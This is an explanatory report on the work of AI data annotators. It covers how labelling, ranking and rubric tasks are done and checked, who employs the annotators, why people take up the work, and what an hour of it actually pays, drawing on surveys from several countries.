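# Why people label data for AI, and how pay, fatigue and pride affect their work

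## What data annotators do and who employs them

Data annotation means adding information to text, images, sound or video, either to train an AI system or to test what it has learned. To a computer, a photograph is a grid of coloured dots, but once people have marked the pedestrians in a hundred thousand photographs, a program can begin to pick out pedestrians by itself. People paid to do this work are called annotators, and the company or researcher that buys the labelled data is the client.

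Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide data annotation into labelling (finding or classifying things), evaluation (judging an item against a rubric or by preference) and production (making something new, such as a caption for a video). A task may take a few seconds and need good eyesight, or take several hours and need a law degree.

### Four tasks, step by step

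To label a pedestrian, an annotator opens one frame from a car's camera beside a list of classes such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. She picks "pedestrian", drags a box from one corner of the figure to the opposite corner, then pulls in each edge until it touches the outermost visible part, such as a heel or an elbow. Drawing the box is easy, but it can be hard to decide whether it should include an umbrella, whether it should stop at a parked van that hides the legs or run down to where the feet must be, and whether somebody pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The client has to settle these points in written guidelines, because two careful people will otherwise settle them differently. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, interviewed ten annotators in China and Australia. Most did general work of this sort, drawing boxes on images for drones, self-driving cars and automated vending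 machines, or annotating audio.

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, building, sky or person. This is more precise than drawing a box round a pedestrian, which also takes in a good deal of pavement. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has just over two million of them, so annotators don't label each one separately. They trace the outline of a region with a series of clicks, close the shape and assign a class, and the software fills in the middle. They might label the large surfaces first and then the objects in front, so that they trace the border between a coat and the road behind it only once. Some tools generate a first guess, which the annotator corrects by zooming in, finding errors such as a lamp post merged with a wall, and redrawing the edge. Railings and bicycle spokes take far longer than their size would suggest. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*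 (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, reports that some platforms require contractors to finish training modules before they may do segmentation, and pay somewhat more for this work.

To rank chatbot answers, an annotator compares two answers to the same user request, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. She checks the facts (one answer recommends bleach, which damages wool) and whether each answer does what the user asked. She then picks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and sometimes explains her choice in a sentence. Developers usually collect thousands of these choices and train a second model to predict them. They then use its predictions to score the chatbot's answers, and adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. If enough annotators favour longer answers because they look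 more thorough, the chatbot's answers become long-winded.

Writing a rubric requires the most knowledge. A lawyer, for example, might invent a realistic request from a tenant who has received a notice to leave and wants to know whether it is valid. She writes the answer a good colleague would give, then breaks it into points that a stranger or another AI model could mark yes or no, such as whether the answer gives the correct notice period, spots the missing signature, warns about the deadline for a reply, and cites no invented cases. She weights the deadline more heavily than clumsy wording, because missing it could lose the tenant their home. She then tries the rubric on a few AI answers and rewrites any point that a bad answer wrongly passes. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam. Developers may apply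 one rubric to many answers, in both training and tests, so one vague point can do harm many times.

### Who employs annotators, and who knows what the data is for

Annotation firms employ people, usually in an office, to label data for clients. Sama, in Kenya and Uganda, and CloudFactory, based in Nepal, do only annotation, while other outsourcing companies also sell customer service. According to GIZ, most jobs at these companies are on short-term contracts, with team leaders and quality auditors close by. Annotators get slightly steadier work than they would online, and they have colleagues to talk to.

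Online platforms such as Appen and Clickworker hand out tasks to independent contractors. They typically pay a piece rate, which is a set amount per finished task rather than per hour, and guarantee no income. Contractors can stop working whenever they want, but tasks may also run out at any time.

Companies such as Mercor recruit professionals. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes Mercor as placing tens of thousands of experts, including doctors and lawyers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Applicants for one non-specialist role, advertised in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. Those who pass work ten to twenty hours a week as independent contractors, on a project that Mercor may extend, shorten or end early. A doctor on Mercor therefore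 has much the same legal standing as somebody who tags photographs on Clickworker, though the companies select workers differently and pay them different amounts.

These arrangements sometimes overlap. Microsoft staff use an internal system to post small tasks for outside contractors, whom Microsoft finds through other companies. Uber began a trial in September 2025 that lets drivers in 12 Indian cities label data through the company.

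At least one other business usually sits between the company that trains a model and the person who labels its data. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, gives several examples: GlobalLogic workers in the United States improved Google's Gemini models, staff at Covalen in Dublin did AI training for Meta, and Scale AI used workers in the Philippines to label data for Google's self-driving car division. A longer chain might run from an AI developer to an annotation firm, a local subcontractor, a team leader and finally the annotator. The developer knows what the model is for, and the annotation firm's project manager knows the client's name and perhaps the model's purpose, but the annotator sees only the guidelines and the items to label.

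People whom the Aapti Institute consulted about Africa reported that annotators there draw boxes and outlines without being told what the data is for, and that layers of subcontracting leave them unsure who is responsible for paying them. Yang's interviewees often could not find out which company they were labelling for, or whether a human or an AI system checked their work. A few consultations and ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but well-qualified annotators also describe not knowing who their work is for. Mercor's advertisement identifies the client only as "a leading AI lab". Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which excerpts a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes a recruit called Katya who joined a project where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists, and where nobody told her whose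 AI it was.

Clients could tell annotators more about what their work is for. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study based on interviews with 52 people who post tasks on platforms, argues that clients have the most influence there because platforms depend on them for profit and workers depend on them for employment. Labs have a commercial reason for some secrecy, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of the tasks they buy. But secrecy can also give annotators less reason to check their work. An annotator who knows that her boxes will train an emergency braking system has more reason to look twice at a half-hidden child behind a van than one who believes they are for counting shoppers.

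### How clients check labels, and what the checks miss

The most direct way to check an annotator's accuracy is to include items the client already has answers for, often supplied by an expert. These answers are called gold labels. If a client slips 50 such images, unmarked, into a queue of 1,000 and the annotator gets 46 of them right, her measured accuracy is 92%. But with only 50 items checked, her accuracy over the whole queue could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

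How closely an annotator's box matches the gold box is usually measured by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the client sets the minimum acceptable score. If the gold box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the annotator's box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, which gives a score of 0.82.

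A client who had gold labels for every item would not need annotators. So teams commonly give the same items to two or more people and measure how often they agree. Here annotators A and B have each said whether 100 street images contain a pedestrian:

| | B: pedestrian | B: none |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 10 | 5 |
| A: none | 5 | 80 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 images. Most of the streets are empty, though, so two people who answered "none" nearly every time without looking would also agree often. Each annotator answered "pedestrian" for 15% of the images, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and can handle more than two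 annotators and missing labels. Researchers have no settled threshold for a good score on either measure.

Agreement also does not prove that the labels are right. If the guidelines never mention wheelchairs, 8 of the 80 images that both annotators called empty could show a wheelchair user whom the client wanted counted. Kappa would still be 0.61, and comparing A's labels with B's would not reveal the eight misses. This is Harvey and colleagues' central complaint about the field. They distinguish annotator error from ambiguous instructions, items that do not contain enough information to decide, and questions on which people's values differ. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that managers often treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though widespread disagreement more likely pointed to unclear instructions or items that could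 not be decided.

Even with good checks, the quality of most of the work depends on the annotator's conscience. In the gold-label example, 950 of the 1,000 images had no known answer, and the annotator decided whether to zoom in on each one. "Effort" here means this kind of care, beyond the minimum the client would accept, and people give it for different reasons. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when somebody does a task because it is interesting or seems worthwhile in itself, like a linguist who enjoys catching a chatbot in a bad translation. Motivation is extrinsic when the person wants something the task brings, such as pay, a rating that opens up more tasks, or a line on a CV. Most annotators probably have some of both, and the mix can shift, since a puzzle that was absorbing for fifty images may be tedious by the thousandth. The two can also conflict when annotators are paid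 by the piece, because someone who takes pride in a clean outline spends longer on it and so earns less per hour.

### From microtasks to expert judgement

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known place to buy this work. Amazon launched it in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Clients posted short tasks that paid a few cents each, such as categorising a product or transcribing a clip, and anyone with an approved account could do them. Researchers used it heavily, and more than 49,000 of its workers labelled the 3.2 million pictures that formed the basis of ImageNet, one of the largest hand-labelled image collections.

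Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, announced on 25 August that the marketplace would close, and shut it permanently on 30 September. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that companies had used to order labels and human review (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

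Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an "assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Krista Pawloski, a long-time worker and organiser, thinks the site had been in decline for years as Amazon put less into it and workers left for rivals. It also cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Clients who can get a model's answer directly have little reason to pay a person to get it for them. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) also links the closure to AI, which now does more of the simple tasks, and adds that specialised companies increasingly package the remaining human work.

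Yang's interviews and the growth of Mercor and its competitors also suggest a wider shift, though one company's decision to drop a neglected product would be weak evidence by itself. All ten people Yang interviewed reported getting less work as AI improved, and what remained was harder and slower. Simple labelling has shrunk but not disappeared, and most of the ten were still doing general tasks.

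### How many people do the work

Nobody has a good count of data annotators. The best recent estimate covers only the United States. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 2024 the industry supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" and about 9,000 full-time employees. The consultancy Oxford Economics produced the figures, but Scale, which sells annotation, commissioned them. The larger figure counts opportunities rather than people, so someone who works on three platforms might be counted three times.

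Most of the larger estimates count something other than data annotators. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that between 154 and 435 million people do online gig work, but acknowledges that no reliable data sources exist. Casilli (2023) notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that this range covers freelancing of every kind, so it includes web designers and translators who have never labelled data. Amazon's documentation said Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 workers, but research from 2018 found only about 2,000 active at any one time. By contrast, Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, an article for the payroll company Deel, counts just over 70,000 "AI trainers" worldwide at the end of 2025, though this is one company's figure for one job title.

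GIZ says there are "millions" of workers worldwide, most of them in poorer countries. That is plausible, given how much of the work firms send there, but no census or representative survey supports it.

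## Why people take up annotation work

Annotators who explain why they took the job mostly mention money, flexible hours, or a wish to work in AI. Many also started because somebody they knew was already doing it. These reasons overlap. A mother of two small children may need the money, and annotation may be the only paid work she can do between nine in the evening and midnight, so asking her to choose between money and hours isn't very useful. Some researchers make annotators choose one reason and others let them select several, and this difference affects the results a good deal.

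### Money and flexible hours

Contractors on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, write prompts and judge chatbot answers. In October 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics emailed a survey to a random selection of Outlier's US contributors and got 914 usable replies. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports the results. The survey listed possible attractions of the work and asked people how far they agreed with each one. Of those who replied, 94% agreed that income had drawn them to the work, 93% agreed about setting their own hours, and 91% about fitting the work around other commitments. About 69% agreed that a passion for AI or an interest in it had drawn them, and 58% agreed about professional development.

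Respondents could agree with all of these statements, and many did, so the strength of their agreement is more informative. 75% strongly agreed about income and 74% about fitting work around other commitments, but only 35% about AI. For most of these contributors, AI seems to have been more a bonus than the reason they signed up.

Half of the 914 annotators had a job or business outside gig work: 23% worked full time, 12% part time and 15% for themselves. Another 25% did only other freelance work, and most of them were looking for a regular job. One in ten were stay-at-home parents or full-time carers, and 7% were students. Scale AI's summary says 94% had other "professional and academic activities", but that figure includes stay-at-home parents, retired people and freelancers looking for regular jobs.

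About 30% of them spent less than ten hours a week on annotation, while 47% spent 20 or more, including 9% who spent at least 40. Some 87% used their earnings for living costs, and 39% expected to cut their spending if the work stopped.

Scale AI paid for the study, and Oxford Economics wrote the questions in consultation with the company. The replies were anonymous, and there is no reason to think that people lied. The bigger problem is the sample, which leaves out everyone outside the United States, office employees of annotation firms, and most likely the people who tried Outlier, earned little and left. Contributors who resented the company may also have been less inclined to spend ten minutes on its survey, and Oxford Economics gives no response rate. Of those who did reply, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. Their answers reveal little about why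 people in other countries, such as Kenya, take up annotation work.

People have to be more selective when they rank their reasons. Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 577 people in nine European countries for their top three reasons for doing paid tasks on online platforms:

| Reason | Main reason | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
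| I can choose my working hours | 30% | 72% |
| My salary is low or irregular | 23% | 47% |
| I prefer to, or must, work from home | 15% | 57% |
| I am unemployed | 14% | 26% |
| My personal situation rules out another job | 11% | 23% |
| I can gain skills that help me find a job | 6% | 19% |
| The situation in my country rules out another job | 1% | 5% |

Nearly half of the sample (49%) worked online mainly because their pay was low or irregular, or because they had no other job or couldn't take one. Another 45% did so mainly for the hours or to work from home. Only 6% gave skills as their main reason, compared with the 58% of Outlier contributors who agreed about professional development. The question format accounts for some of that gap, but the two groups also do different work. Miceli and colleagues recruited through Prolific, where most tasks are questionnaires for academics, and few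 people expect these to lead to a career. The typical respondent earned €20 to €25 a month. Interest in AI was not among the reasons respondents could choose.

Miceli and colleagues also warn against taking a preference for flexible hours as a sign that workers are financially comfortable. Someone with a long commute and shifts that change every week may need work she can do at odd times because her main job pays too little. Their project campaigned for better protection of platform workers and was supported by the Left group in the European Parliament, so they had a stake in the answer too. But the Outlier figures partly support their warning. Among contributors who valued flexibility, half wanted to avoid clashes with another job, 36% wanted to top up an unstable income, 31% had children or other people to look after, and 23% wanted time for hobbies.

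Claartje ter Hoeven, who studies platform workers at Utrecht University, and her team conducted 137 interviews across Europe. WageIndicator Foundation's *Ghostwork* describes two of the harder cases they heard about. A neuroscientist with a medical condition needed more time to get up in the morning and had to stop working at her university. A migrant in Germany had had such unpleasant bosses that he preferred to work at home and take his tasks from an algorithm. The neuroscientist might have no income without flexible hours, so for her the two are hardly separate reasons.

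### Four groups of platform workers

Ter Hoeven and two colleagues have also sorted platform workers by their circumstances. Morgan, van Zoonen and ter Hoeven (2023), in *Lost in the crowd?*, surveyed 5,239 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2021. They used six platforms, though two thirds of the respondents came from Clickworker. They recorded eight facts about each person: age, gender, education, citizenship, years of platform work, weekly hours, the share of personal income that came from platforms, and whether the household earned more than the national average. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into a small number of groups whose members resemble each other. They settled on four groups and gave them names:

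| | Explorers | Enthusiasts | Supplementers | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 73.5% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Average age | 30 | 50 | 41 | 33 |
| Years of platform work | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Hours a week | 8.6 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 24.7 |
| Share of personal income from platforms | 9% | 8% | 12% | 79% |
| Household income above national average | 49% | 69% | 51% | 37% |

According to WageIndicator Foundation, ter Hoeven distinguished these groups by their motives. But none of the eight facts is a motive, so the names are guesses about what the facts mean. An "enthusiast" is about 50, comes from a fairly well-off household and earns little from platforms. Such a person may do the work out of enthusiasm or boredom. WageIndicator Foundation also says explorers include older people who treat the tasks like a game of Candy Crush, but the average explorer is 30. Supplementers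 get only a slightly larger share of their income from platforms than explorers do, and stand out mainly because they have done the work for eight years.

The groups are more useful for showing who relies on the money. Dependents make up 8% of the sample, but they work nearly three times as long as explorers, so they do nearly a fifth of the total hours. People who need the income therefore produce more of the labels a client buys from a platform than you would expect from their numbers.

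### Interest in AI, and how firms encouraged it

AI was a much bigger part of the attraction for annotators at Indian firms. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, three researchers at Google, interviewed 25 of these annotators for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) between December 2020 and July 2021. They also interviewed ten people who managed annotation projects and twelve who used the results. Most of the annotators labelled images or video for self-driving cars, and all had degrees in engineering or technology. The researchers considered whether their recruitment agency had only sent them graduates, but concluded that Indian firms required a degree. They heard of similar practices in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines.

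Almost all the annotators recalled being excited to join an industry at the centre of the AI boom, and more than half had seen annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. One had heard that annotation was new in India and joined because he thought it had "some growth". Another, in a small town on the west coast, had seen the number of annotation companies there grow from two or three to between six and eight in a year.

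Interest of this kind is largely extrinsic because it rests on the hope of a career. Someone who wants to be an engineer will be happy annotating only as long as the job seems to lead there, whereas someone fascinated by how a car learns to recognise a cyclist might happily annotate for years. Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, and he credited online courses. A questionnaire item about "interest in AI" does not distinguish between these two motives.

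Outlier's contributors also had career hopes, though more cautious ones. Three quarters hoped to use their skills in a later AI or technology job, but only 57% believed the work would help them get another job in AI. When Oxford Economics asked where they saw themselves in five to ten years, half chose a full-time or part-time job in AI or a related field, 20% chose a job in a different industry, and 17% chose a business of their own.

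In India, firms raised applicants' hopes from the first advertisement. According to Wang and colleagues, a typical one presented annotation as well paid, respectable and part of a grand AI project. One interviewer asked an applicant which self-driving cars he liked and how tagged images could help train the models inside them. Applicants then had to show in a technical round that they could program in languages such as C, Java or Python. Some had to write a short, basic program that checks whether a number is odd or even.

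None of the 25 had needed to write code as an annotator. Some suggested that free labelling tools might need extra features, but adding those would require Python or HTML rather than C or Java, and firms had technical teams to do it. An applicant could not know this, so if a company tests her programming, she has every reason to expect that she will program, or at least work alongside people who do. The test also makes the job look harder to get, and therefore more desirable.

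Wang and colleagues think that the industry crafts this story on purpose. They may be right, but there is also a practical explanation. An easy coding test, like the degree requirement, weeds out people who have exaggerated their CVs or can't follow instructions. One manager said that asking for a degree was a quick way to find people who could read English, use a computer and understand what the labels were for. Whatever the firms intended, the applicant came away with the same impression. It faded soon after she started, because the orientation training, usually two weeks, covered tools and procedures and hardly mentioned AI.

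One annotator said that firms also preferred recruits with no annotation experience, because experienced people expected more money, and that firms hired experienced people mainly for short projects. So the recruits most likely to get a long-term job were the least able to tell whether the advertisement was accurate.

### Coming in through a friend

Job seekers can check an advertisement by asking somebody who already works for the company. Nearly half of Wang and colleagues' annotators had found their current job through a friend, a classmate or another contact from their old college. The other common routes were campus recruitment and online job sites.

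A friend can tell an applicant what an advertisement leaves out, such as whether the salary arrives on time, how many images she will have to label in a day, and that the frightening coding test is about odd and even numbers. She also has good reason to believe it, since a friend who misled her would have to face her at work. This matters most with small, unknown companies. In a town where the number of annotation firms has roughly tripled in a year, most are too new to have a reputation.

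For the firm, a referral is a cheap way to screen people. One annotator's employer took on about a hundred extra people when a client kept adding to an order. A firm in that position could ask its own annotators, some of whom studied with their classmates for four years and know which of them are careful. If it advertised instead, it could sort through a few thousand CVs and still not know who would turn up on time. Annotators won't usually recommend someone who would do the job badly, because they would have to share a project with that person and answer for the choice.

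Hiring through friends may also make the data worse. It tends to bring in people from the same colleges and towns, who could miss the same things. Annotators who all grew up in one city may agree perfectly about where a pavement ends and still be wrong about streets elsewhere.

Of the 25 annotators, twelve came to the work through friends and thirteen hoped for an engineering career. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these groups overlap, and they could be entirely different people. If they do overlap, it is odd that people with friends in the job still expected to become AI engineers. Perhaps the friends had only just started and believed it themselves. Annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months, so a friend might have been only a few months ahead.

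A personal introduction mostly explains how someone got a job, but it can also make her want one. A graduate who has never heard of annotation may start to consider it when a classmate has been earning a steady salary from it for six months. Without that classmate, she might never have applied, however much she needed the money or liked the idea of AI.

### Evidence from China, Japan and Korea

No survey from China, Japan or Korea seems to measure how many annotators start out of interest in AI, how many for a side income and how many through people they know. The Chinese evidence is about either the appeal of AI in general or particular groups of annotators.

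AI jobs appeal to many Chinese workers. China Daily's *Survey finds industry leads, with 57.2% willing to take up positions* (2025) describes a survey of 37,980 users of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, in which 49.2% of those thinking of changing jobs hoped to move into AI. Mentioning AI in a job advertisement should therefore help attract applicants, although most of these people presumably had better jobs than annotation in mind.

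In *可见、遮蔽与调适*, 郑 and 张 (2024) studied posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that annotation had a favourable image there. People had hopes for the job's pay, status and prospects. But when the researchers interviewed annotators in depth, they found work closer to an online assembly line controlled by algorithms. Some annotators responded by learning new skills or moving away from the platforms.

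Other people had little choice about taking up the work. Rest of World (2023) interviewed a computer science student, identified by the pseudonym Lucy, who had expected to learn to code. Her school made the whole class label data as an internship, for about 1,000 yuan ($137) a month, and would not let anyone graduate without finishing it.

Guo, an annotator on a self-driving car project, values his job but had few others to choose from. A childhood fever left him with muddled speech, according to the online magazine Sixth Tone, and occasional tremors in his left hand ruled out finer technical or assembly work. He can annotate without having to talk to anyone, and said he was relieved that "the fear of having to speak is gone". Most of his fellow annotators are also disabled.

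夏 and 吳 (2025) studied disabled Chinese annotators for two years. In *數字勞動框架下的平台勞工能動性*, they stress the importance of organisations that disabled people run themselves. These organisations bring some human judgement into work that algorithms otherwise control strictly. They may also help a disabled applicant somewhat as a classmate helps an Indian graduate, since an organisation she already trusts can tell her which work she can manage.

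### Why people stay

People's reasons can change once they know the job. Most of the Indian annotators who had hoped to become engineers soon understood how far labelling was from engineering, but many stayed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this discovery itself kept many of them there, presumably because annotation had not prepared them for much else. About a third of the 25 annotators had lost a job because of the pandemic, which probably made them slower to resign. Many were also proud of their part in building AI, some liked moving to a new project every few months, and one woman enjoyed labelling videos because they let her see snow.

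Workers may stay on a platform because moving is a nuisance, even if they first chose it almost at random. Each platform has its own entrance tests and ratings, which workers usually can't take with them, so someone with hundreds of approved tasks has to start again as a beginner elsewhere. Miceli and colleagues give the difficulty of moving as the reason people use so few platforms, and 59% of their respondents had only ever used Prolific.

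Surveys of current workers mix up the reasons people start with the reasons they stay, because people who stay longer are more likely to be surveyed. Suppose 100 people join a platform every month out of curiosity about AI and leave after one month, while another 100 join every month for extra income and stay for a year. On any given day, the platform has 100 workers who joined out of curiosity and 1,200 who joined for the income. In a random survey, fewer than 8% of workers would give curiosity as their reason for joining, even though half of all new workers join for that reason.

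Memory also makes it harder to learn why people start. A contributor who joined Outlier hoping for a career in AI but now uses it to pay the electricity bill may well tell a researcher that she joined for the income. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in their first week and again a year later, including those who had left. Neither Scale AI's survey nor the one by Miceli and colleagues did this.

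### A graduate with only one offer

A mechanical engineering graduate might apply for thirty jobs and get one offer, from an annotation firm. If asked why she took it, she might say she is interested in AI.

She needed an income and would probably have accepted any office job, so her interest in AI made no difference to her decision. But the interest can be sincere even though she had only one offer. It may be why an annotation firm was one of the thirty employers she applied to, and it may matter again when she decides whether to read the guidelines twice or whether to leave for a call centre.

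Two questions would help separate her need for a job from her interest in AI. Would she have typed up invoices for the same firm at the same salary? If so, she didn't need an interest in AI to accept. Would she still have chosen annotation if a call centre had offered her the same salary at the same time? If so, her interest is real, and asking how much more the call centre would have had to pay would show how strong it is. She can consistently answer yes to both, in which case need explains why she took a job at all, and interest in AI explains why she preferred this one.

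Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their 25 annotators had other offers when they started. Their interviews are good evidence that annotators hoped for a future in AI, but much weaker evidence that any of them gave up other opportunities for it. Researchers could learn more by also asking annotators what other paid work they could have started the month they began.

Firms would also benefit from knowing why their annotators took the job. A recruit who had no alternative will probably put up with dull work until one appears, while someone who turned down a better salary to work in AI may leave as soon as she realises that the job involves no coding.

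## What an hour of annotation work pays

An advertised hourly rate covers only the hours that the company agrees to count as work. With a piece rate, hourly pay depends on how fast the annotator works and how hard the items are. At 5 cents a box, an annotator who draws 300 boxes an hour makes $15. On blurry night scenes, she might draw only 150 and make $7.50.

Effective hourly earnings also take account of the time for which she gets nothing:

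effective hourly earnings = total pay ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose an annotator works 10 paid hours at an advertised rate of $20 an hour. She also spends 5 unpaid hours, 2 on training and 3 waiting for tasks. She earns $200 for 15 hours, or $13.33 an hour, a third less than the advertised rate.

It's debatable whether all three hours of waiting should count as work. If she gets a notification when new tasks arrive and they stay in her queue until she opens them, she can cook dinner in the meantime. If other people take them within seconds, she has to keep refreshing the page. Leaving out the waiting gives $16.67 an hour, so two honest annotators with identical weeks could report hourly pay that differs by more than $3.

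Fees and taxes reduce her earnings further. Contractors in the United States, for example, pay the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own, which takes around another 7% of their pay.

### How unpaid hours add up

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton in England, who joined Outlier in December 2024 to make extra money before starting a PhD in literature. Outlier paid $15 an hour, which was a few cents above the UK minimum wage at the time. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he made at most $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

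Other Outlier contributors estimated to AlgorithmWatch that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned around $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are rough guesses by people who agreed to talk to journalists about exploitation, and some contributors surely earn more. But AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them. If the same share of time were unpaid, a $20 hourly rate would fall to about $13.

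Annotators can also finish or nearly finish a task and earn nothing. Some Outlier projects set a maximum time for each task, after which the task expires and the contributor loses all the pay for it. Someone on $20 an hour who runs out of time on one in five hour-long tasks averages $16 an hour.

### What American annotators told a union

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a fuller picture of pay in the United States. It was written by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors who work for Google's parent company and is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them on Zoom for about an hour each.

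TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through networks of workers. According to its introduction, the survey was open to adults in the United States who had worked with data for AI systems in the tech industry in the previous six months, including content moderators as well as annotators. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

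Their median wage was $15 an hour, but it varied with the type of contract:

| Type of contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

(Elsewhere in the same study, the share of contractors is 23%.)

AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply the median wage by the median of 29 paid hours a week to get $22,620 a year. This is only a rough guide to anyone's income, because it assumes 52 weeks of work a year and the person with the median wage may not work the median hours. More than half of the respondents also had at least one other job.

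These wages are for paid hours only. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay when there were no tasks. Somebody on $15 an hour who works 29 paid hours and waits another eight without pay earns $435 in 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

Few respondents had done this calculation themselves. Of the 22 who had, 16 believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. That isn't strong evidence about everyone else, since a single bad week would count, and people who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to do the calculation.

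Among contractors, 56% got nothing for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Of all respondents, 53% got nothing for the tests they had to take to qualify for jobs. One contributor to several platforms pointed out that you can pass a test and still get no work. A Welocalize rater in Ohio said the company "suggested" training so it didn't have to pay for it.

Platforms or employers had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those people received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier contributor got a notice about breaking community guidelines, emailed support and received what looked like a template reply. Three months later a manager got the account restored, which led the contributor to think that an automatic system had flagged it for no good reason. Another respondent knew a man who was locked out of his account for two years with close to $1,000 in it.

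Pay for the same work can also depend on whether a worker is hired directly or through a staffing agency. GlobalLogic hires raters both ways, and The Nation (2025) reports that those hired through agencies made only about two thirds as much as those hired directly, after the agencies took their cut.

### What a union's sample can show

People who answer a union's survey about their working conditions are more likely than others to have complaints. Respondents also read in the introduction that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". So the study can't establish what share of all American annotators wait for more than eight hours a week, or have lost an account. It also can't reliably rank the employers, because its 160 respondents were spread over 28 of them, and the contractors' median wage is based on only 21 answers.

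It can show that these practices exist at large companies, and the interviews explain how they work. One Telus worker described reviewing a long YouTube video when the company's estimated time was five minutes. He said that if he took ten minutes to do it properly, he got paid for five. At $14 an hour, the rate another Telus rater said he earned, that would reduce the pay to $7 an hour.

The wage figures are probably more reliable than the answers about waiting, because people usually know their hourly rate but have to guess how long they waited last week. A $15 wage isn't unusual. According to the payroll company Deel, 30.3% of AI trainers earn $15 to $20 an hour. But 19.1% earn $50 to $75 and 6.1% earn $100 or more, and the union's survey reached few people who earn that much. Deel's figures cover several countries, though 58% of the trainers are in the United States.

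Scale AI's survey of Outlier contributors has roughly the opposite problem, because it probably missed the most dissatisfied contributors. Averaging the two surveys' results wouldn't fix this, because nobody knows how many people each survey missed.

### Monthly and hourly earnings in Egypt

Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed people on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024 for *Data Work in Egypt* (2025). They posted the questionnaire in Arabic as a task on each platform and got 639 complete responses and about 300 partial ones. About 83% of those who answered the question said they did the work mainly because they needed the money.

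Of the 599 people who reported their earnings for the previous month, nearly half had made less than $30, and about 4% had made more than $300. The average was about $59, which a few high earners must have pulled up. Egypt's minimum wage was about $147 a month.

Low monthly earnings don't necessarily mean low hourly pay. Someone who makes $30 in a month may have worked six hours at $5 an hour or 60 hours at 50 cents. Raymond and colleagues found that people spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and put their average earnings at $1.22 an hour. They put the average hourly wage in Egypt at $1.01. The minimum wage there works out to about 71 cents an hour over a 48-hour week.

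The average respondent earned about 70% more than the minimum wage per hour but only 40% of it per month. Part of the reason is that many had other jobs and did platform work on the side. But respondents also complained that the flow of tasks was unreliable, which can keep monthly income low even at a decent hourly rate. Many people's earnings varied greatly over three months.

The $1.22 figure is uncertain because respondents had to estimate their hours, and some may have left out the time they spent looking for tasks. Women appear to do more of this searching, since 51% of them checked for new work more than once a day, compared with 38% of men.

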